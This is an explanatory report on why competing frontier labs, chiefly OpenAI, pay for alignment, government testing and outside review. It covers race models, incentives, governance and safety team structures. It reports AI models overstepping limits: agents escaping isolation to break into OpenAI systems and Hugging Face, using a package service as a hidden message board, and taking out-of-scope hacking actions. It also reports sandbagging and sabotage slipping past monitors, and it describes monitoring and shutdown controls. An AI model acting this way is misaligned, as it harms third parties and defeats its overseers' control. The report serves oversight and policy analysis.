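# Why competing AI labs such as OpenAI pay for alignment work, government testing and outside feedback

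## Frontier labs, their models and the bodies that check them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The United States has about half a dozen and China a few more. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and each tries to release the best model first. They also pay for alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. Several of them give government testers access to models before release and invite outside groups to look for faults. Some of this work costs little, but some of it delays products. In 2026, OpenAI twice halted training of leading models for safety reasons.

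### The labs and what they sell

OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT and sells access to them. Individuals and companies subscribe to ChatGPT, while software developers pay by volume to use the models in their own programs through an interface called an API. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* listed a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Microsoft and Amazon also offer the model through their cloud services.

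Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which sells its Claude models in much the same way. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, builds Gemini, which Google also puts into its search engine and phones. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and also trains its own. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns its money from advertising and builds AI into its apps. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. In China, the best-known labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and the lab cannot take it back.

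For many customers these products are near substitutes. In its own launch table, OpenAI reported that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. In the same table, Astra trailed by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. With gaps this small, a few weeks' delay may decide which company sells the better model.

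### One model from pretraining to release

Astra is a useful example because OpenAI has published a lot about how it was released. Like any such model, it began with pretraining, in which a cluster of computers processes an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information, and changed its composition to improve alignment, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A model in pretraining takes no actions in the world, so the safety decisions at this stage are mostly about what data to include and whether to start the run.

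Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. This is how models like Astra learn to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer. Many of the tasks give the model a computer and some tools and let it work through a long series of steps with nobody watching each one. A model at this stage can do real damage and may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI noted in October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

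In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this. The fullest account of what OpenAI changed afterwards is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they wrote files into an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board. They reached the internet through the same service.

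OpenAI now divides work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes this scheme and its four layers of protection: alignment training, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because nobody can yet vouch for the model's alignment. Research also calls for caution because OpenAI sometimes runs far larger setups there than customers ever see, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

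In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September an agent working on a training task that involved search sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time people take to decide to give the order.

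Internal deployment means use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, before or without public release. At OpenAI, a model deployed internally can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before Astra got this access, it had to pass the tests OpenAI requires before staff can use a model, called blocking alignment evaluations, and then go through a period of restricted use. One kind of test replays recorded work from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check how a new model would have behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 such tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

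Staff use sometimes tests a model better than formal evaluations do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave a small number of employees a model built for very long tasks and saw types of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had learned.

OpenAI runs more tests before releasing a model to the public, and outsiders also test the most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. After release, classifiers, smaller programs that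 sort behaviour into safe and unsafe, check Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it and can halt a task midway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

Much of this depends on being able to read the chain of thought, which is getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and includes less incriminating material in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, the ability to stop a model is less useful if monitoring alerts people to problems less often.

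### The outside checkers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce, is the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

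The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests and researches frontier models for the British government. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI said that it offers expertise and does not seek to impose requirements. It also named a partner, the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which looks like CAISI under a new name.

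The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its work therefore involves legal duties, whereas CAISI and AISI rely on cooperation. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company's practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian transparency law.

METR and Apollo Research are private organisations. METR measures what AI agents can accomplish on their own, while Apollo looks for deception and hidden aims. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each published an investigation. Apollo and AISI both tested Astra, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the market analysis firm Futurum Group.

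A tester can take part in the process without seeing the finished product. Earlier in 2026, AISI could not verify that GPT-5.5's final set of safeguards worked, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that they did.

### What alignment is, and what it is not

People use "safety" for several jobs that different teams do. A model such as Astra can find unknown flaws in software. If a criminal gets the model to attack a hospital, that is misuse, which is harm done by a person with the model's help. If, during a legitimate task, the model attacks a system nobody told it to target, that is an alignment failure. If a spy copies the weights and runs the model without safeguards, the lab's security has failed. When OpenAI trains Astra not to take part in romantic role play with users under 18, it is applying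 product policy, a decision about what the product should do and for whom.

Preventing misuse, securing a model and aligning it therefore take different work. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the research institute GovAI, lists five practices against misuse: filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, later training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release. Security means protecting the weights and training systems and limiting access to them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers these measures stage by stage. None of these practices would give a model the right goals, so a well-guarded model can still be badly aligned. Alignment doesn't correct a bad policy either, because a well-aligned model will carry it out faithfully.

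Security and alignment work overlap. Labs now use isolation, a security measure, to contain their own models as well as to keep intruders out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur as models act more on their own. He argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an agent trained and told to do harm will probably go further than its operator intended.

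Pachocki's essay also divides alignment into two kinds. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. When a user added a requirement halfway through a long task, earlier models sometimes mistook it for a new goal and forgot the original request. OpenAI says Astra handles this better. Value alignment is whether the model holds to general principles and acts reasonably when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unlike anything in training. The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious example of value alignment failing. The agents kept working at their task, as goal alignment roughly requires, but broke into other people's systems to do it. Pachocki admits that the line between the two is blurry, since caring about a goal properly involves working out what the person meant by it. He thinks value alignment is the kind that matters in the long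 run.

Labs currently train for alignment in two main ways, according to Pachocki. The first builds it into reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI, rewards the model based on how well its actions fit a written specification or "constitution", or based on a preference model (a program that predicts which answers people would favour, descended from training on human ratings). This works well on average but is brittle, because it depends on training having covered the right situations or on the model generalising from them. At Hugging Face, the agents never tried to manipulate people, but they ignored other limits, against the spirit of their training. The second way uses pretraining. Developers write data that encourages good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned from human text. This can fail if enough further training rewards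 the model for reaching very hard objectives, because the model can learn to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model. OpenAI invests in both approaches and in mixtures of them.

*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praises the essay highly but objects that it treats OpenAI's rulebook and Anthropic's constitution as two lists of goals, when Anthropic is trying to form a character. The commentator also distrusts the claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol and would prefer a precise figure, such as the percentage drop in misbehaviour on typical tasks.

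That complaint has some merit. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and the chance to go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But six days after launch, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Futurum Group reports that in a minority of AISI's cases, Astra still took actions outside its scope, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions spelled out the scope. Astra does seem to be an improvement on Sol, though how much of one depends on who is testing and how.

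Alignment work is expensive and unfinished, and the people in charge of it know that. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had justified safety work in general on the grounds that the risks of superintelligent systems are potentially catastrophic and that studying alignment could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. Those are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but a firm that does it alone bears the delay, while much of the benefit of safer technology goes to everyone else, including its rivals. Why, then, do firms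 in a hurry pay for work that can delay them?

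## What a race is, and why a lab in one might still pay for safety

How much a lab can afford to spend on safety depends on what it loses by finishing second. A race is a competition in which being first is worth so much that each side gains by cutting safety work. In most business competition, being first is worth less. Two carmakers that launch similar models a month apart will both sell cars, and launching a month late hurts a carmaker less than selling cars with bad brakes, which brings lawsuits, a recall and lost customers.

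Rivalry can also be bad for firms and good for everyone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the example of a price war in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They worried that AI companies might instead save time by skimping on safety, leaving both the public and themselves worse off. They acknowledge that this depends on a first-mover advantage, which may not exist. The first company to develop something can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and its customers may not want the trouble of switching. But latecomers can copy the leader and enter the market once they know more about it and the regulations. The labs could also be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finishing line. The close results between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 look more like that kind of race.

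### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal account of an AI race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't change these probabilities, because those teams finish too late.

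A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The number e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of just under s − D. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the second team gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

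s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's expected payoff from winning equals its safety level, s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses more than D/e, the second team has a reason to cut its own precautions and win. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from staying behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried 0.6 instead, the second team could win at almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, and it would go for it. Other leads and levels of enmity give the leader these levels of safety:

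| Lead (D) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles safety, up to a maximum of 1. When the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions, no matter how slight the enmity is. In the first example, both teams would do better if the second could commit to not overtaking. The leader could then choose complete safety, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

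To calculate average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters relative to corner-cutting. If µ and e are both 1 and all capabilities are public, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. The risk is higher with five because a larger field usually leaves the leader with a closer rival.

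Their most surprising result is that information raises the risk of disaster. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. The chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. It is 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everything is public. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader skimps on safety if its rival is close behind. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, but the other comparisons have exceptions. If skill counts for little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private. If teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, since the winner is less likely to be weak.

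### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

Of the model's assumptions, the single winner fits today's market least well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn money from their AI models at the same time. In the model's terms, e is low, because a lab whose rival succeeds still has a good business. That could change if AI development became extremely rapid. Askell and colleagues note that the gaps between companies would then probably grow, and the leader might get far enough ahead to undermine the others.

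Subtracting safety from capability means that precautions can only slow a team down. Some do, such as running a second program to monitor a model, which uses computing power without making the model cleverer. But a model that keeps to its instructions over a long task is both better aligned and more useful. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because teams still face pressure to cut safety work when spending the same money elsewhere would speed up development more.

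The third assumption is that a disaster ruins everyone equally. This gives the leader some reason to be careful even without customers, courts or regulators, but it also means that no team can protect itself from a careless rival. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, puts the risk on the unsafe developer alone, so a careful firm can profit when a careless one fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a third possibility, in which much of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as someone depicted in sexual images that another person made with AI. When a harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, the company that could have prevented it has little financial reason to do so. The Hugging Face break-in was a mixture of these cases, since it damaged OpenAI and an outside company but left OpenAI's main rivals unharmed.

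### Why other industries don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't all abandon testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a drug company pays for much of the harm its failures cause. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts make firms compensate people they injure. Regulators can fine a firm or require tests before it sells anything. Together, these pressures make it hard for competition to push safety below a certain level.

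All three work less well for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developer may misjudge the risk. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country. Courts act after the harm, and no company can pay out more than it has, so a lab facing a small chance of an enormous disaster may count only the loss of the firm's own value. If a single advance could put a company years ahead, that company might win the race before customers or courts could respond.

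When outside pressure falls short, companies may still keep each other careful by cooperating. Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so firms that cooperate still compete on everything else. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lab that cuts safety alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If p is the chance that the other lab cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p and cutting safety is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Cutting safety is always worth more, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that fines and lost customers reduce the payoff for cutting safety alone from 4 to 2. Cutting safety is then worth p + 1, so cooperating is better whenever p is above one half.

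"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make a lab more likely to cooperate, each of which changes a number in this calculation: the lab is more confident that others will cooperate, gains more when everyone does, loses less if it is careful alone, gains less by taking advantage of a careful rival, or loses more if everyone is careless. Repeated dealings also help, because a lab that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly in part because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties.

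### Newer models and an experiment

Economists returned to the subject in 2026, and most confirm that competition adds risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people). When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe and staying in gives it a chance of winning.

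*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would still be 53.6%. In this scenario, then, extra safety research reduces the risk much less than slowing down does. One lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

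These figures depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also attributes most of the racing to the contest for first place, but this result comes partly from how the model is set up. Gan assumes that the labs put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the harm explain why a lab would forgo a reduction of just 0.0075. The contest accounts for the rest because it is the only other force in the model. The calculation shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but doesn't establish whether it is that strong.

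Two papers by Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does, but if it is high, each would stop if the other did. When a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. When firms find out slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chose its safety level once, so it could use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas here a firm can use it to respond when its rival stops. Faster detection isn't always better, though, because a firm that moderately trusts its rival may wait for the other to stop first.

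*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds safety research that improves at a steady rate, and allows firms to pause and restart. At low levels of risk, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, both racing and waiting for safety to catch up are stable, and at high levels, racing is no longer stable. Waiting is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In both papers, a lab's behavior depends heavily on its estimate of the danger, so two labs with the same customers and rivals could behave quite differently if one of them thought a disaster was unlikely.

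*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prisoner's dilemma misdescribes the situation. The paper claims that people overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up, and unsafe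 play was about as common at 60% as at 90%.

After their main predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The most reliable was that people imitated their opponents, and were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but the statistical support for this depended on which other factors the analysis included. Because both findings came from this later search, they need a fresh test. The participants also weren't running companies, and each risked only their own payoff. Still, the results suggest that a visibly careful rival can make others more careful.

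### Reasons that come from the danger

A lab in a race could have at least eight reasons to pay for safety, and several may apply to the same decision. Looking for spending that only one reason predicts helps to tell them apart.

The simplest reason is that the lab's leaders believe in the danger. They must think that a disaster is reasonably likely and that their own precautions would make it less likely. The second belief is harder to defend, because a careful lab gains little protection if a rival builds the same thing carelessly. A lab with this motive would spend money on dangers that customers never notice and courts are unlikely to punish, and it would do so before anyone outside complained. Halting training of a model that the lab never meant to sell would be good evidence of this motive.

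A lab may also pay for safety because it needs its rivals to slow down. This applies only if the lab would prefer a slower race, would lose too much by slowing alone, and can influence others by acting first or by supporting rules that bind everyone. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Bueno de Mesquita on how this could explain why AI companies call for regulation, since common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the model discussed there, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. But commitments are hard to make credible, and a rival may take the lead instead. A lab with this motive would make its promises conditional on what others do and let outsiders verify that it was keeping them. A lab motivated only by belief in the danger would have less reason to seek verification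 and might slow down regardless of its rivals.

### Commercial reasons

Safety work may win a lab customers by making them trust its models. This requires customers to care about safety, be able to tell a safer model from a riskier one, and buy accordingly. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. The post shows that OpenAI gives trust as a reason, but it is weak evidence that trust determines what the company spends, since it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when any company would want to sound trustworthy. Lehane is also writing about trust in AI generally, which all the labs share, so a lab could hope to benefit from its competitors' safety work without paying for its own.

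One objection is that customers can't judge what they are buying. If winning customers' trust were the main motive, labs would concentrate on failures that customers can see, such as a chatbot insulting someone, and neglect failures inside the lab. Sales figures would be better evidence, because they could show whether business customers leave after an incident or pay more for a model that independent testers have praised.

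A closely related reason is that safety makes a better product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. One of the examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. Each business has a cost per unit of output of

a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the cost of accidents, and β is how quickly training removes them. If β were one half, four times as much data would halve the accident cost.

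In this market, competition can increase spending on safety. A business whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, so each business generally invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive. It can charge higher access fees for a safer model, but it has to bargain over those fees and may not recover the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the argument is much better at explaining why a lab would train a chatbot to be polite or avoid giving bad advice than why it would prepare for a model trying to escape its control.

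OpenAI reports that Astra is better at handling requirements added halfway through a task, which gives some direct support for the product motive. OpenAI counts this as an improvement in alignment, but customers would also see it as a better product. However, OpenAI also pays for monitoring that can interrupt a customer's work. Product quality doesn't explain that very well, unless the monitoring prevents failures that would disrupt customers' work more. A lab that cared only about product quality would fund alignment only until users stopped noticing the difference.

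A lab might also pay for safety to avoid liability. This motive depends on victims being able to trace a harm to the lab and win in court, and on safety work either preventing the harm or helping the lab's defence. A company's limited assets again weaken the motive, especially for a young firm that might not survive losing the race anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to insure themselves against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. If a lab is trying to avoid liability, its safety spending should rise when the law changes or a court rules against a competitor, go mostly to harms with an identifiable victim, and produce a lot of paperwork.

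A few thousand people have the skills to build these models, and some of them care whether the result is dangerous. If enough of them would leave a careless lab, or refuse to join one, paying for a safety team also helps a lab hire and keep staff. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that technology workers had already shown strong concern about the social effects of what they built. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes significant turnover among the company's safety staff, including a head of safety systems who announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in. That turnover doesn't show why people left, or that OpenAI spent more to keep the others.

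The turnover could even count as evidence against this motive, since a lab desperate to keep such people would presumably have tried harder. A lab may also lose safety researchers and still attract plenty of engineers who want high pay and the largest computers. Stronger evidence for the motive would be a lab restoring computing power or authority to a safety team after resignations, or researchers accepting less money to work somewhere they considered more careful.

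### Reasons that involve governments

Government contracts could make safety spending worthwhile for a lab if agencies buy enough and prefer suppliers whose models have passed independent tests. But a government customer may want fewer restrictions on a model, particularly for military work. If contracts are the motive, we would expect labs to do the safety work that those contracts require, and to do less on products that governments don't buy. We would also expect less safety work at labs with no prospect of selling to governments.

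A lab may also invest in safety to shape future rules. If regulation is coming and lawmakers tend to copy existing practice, a lab that already has a safety framework and a testing programme will find the eventual law easier to meet. The extreme form of this is regulatory capture, where companies obtain rules that protect them from competitors. But a lab can't be sure of getting the rules it wants, and lawmakers may decide that good voluntary practice makes a law unnecessary. The best test of a lab's motive is how it responds to a proposal that goes beyond what it already does. A lab that wants rules to suit itself will resist, while one that needs its rivals to slow down has reason to accept a rule that restricts it, provided the rule also binds them.

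### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised more than ordinary commercial reasons would require. It was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

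In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is a promise to have no enmity (e = 0) towards the right kind of rival, which leaves a team no reason to cut its precautions in order to win. But the promise can calm a race only if rivals believe it, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also have to accept that a competitor had good enough values and was close to success. When several labs are about equally close, it isn't clear which one the others should help.

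It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't repeat it, and says instead that OpenAI expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. But the Charter is still on the company's website, and according to Not For Private Gain, the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure require the company to adopt it. Not For Private Gain also asks OpenAI to confirm that the promise stands and explain how it would keep it.

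OpenAI's restructuring may have raised the value of winning the race. Ebrahim's *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes how OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the change removed the cap. Profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, so investors now have more to gain if OpenAI makes extremely large profits.

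The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation still appoints every director. Ebrahim therefore confuses shares with votes on who runs the company when concluding that the nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this arrangement as a way for the mission and commercial success to advance together.

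The weak point is that most of the people overseeing the company also run it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director.

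Critics also point out that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its mission, which earlier filings had described as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the change with the restructuring, and Ebrahim reads it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. But the new wording, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", nearly matches the 2018 Charter, which has a whole section on safety. The committee's use of its powers is better evidence than the wording. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that nobody there had resisted. OpenAI hasn't published the details of either delay.

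## How labs organise their alignment teams

Kolter's committee can delay a model, but it relies on the company's leaders to tell it what the tests found. Employees design those tests, do the alignment research and raise the first objections. How much they can see and stop depends on where they work within the company. Labs organise this work in three basic ways, and most large labs combine them.

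| Form | What it can see | Whom it reports to | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team with its own mandate | Its own research, and whatever models and computing power the lab gives it | Its own head, who answers to a senior executive | Usually nothing directly, though its head can object |
| Specialists inside model-building teams | Training runs and test results, day by day | The manager responsible for the model | Small things early on, unless that manager disagrees |
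| Central review office | The evidence that other teams submit | Top management or the board | A release, if the lab's rules give it that power |

If a new model starts hiding mistakes in the code it writes, a specialist on the training team might notice within a day and change what the training rewards. A separate team might spend a year studying why training produces this behaviour. A central office would probably read about the problem in a report before launch and could recommend a delay.

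OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, is a central review office, but a fairly weak one because top management can overrule it. Most of the company's reorganisations have involved the other two forms.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a separate team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount.

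The wording of the pledge left a lot open to interpretation. "To date" limited it to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller part of the company's total as it bought more. Nobody told the team how OpenAI would spread the amount over four years. One of Kahn's sources listed some possible readings: 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team lasted only ten months, so under the last reading OpenAI would have had to provide at most 2% in that time.

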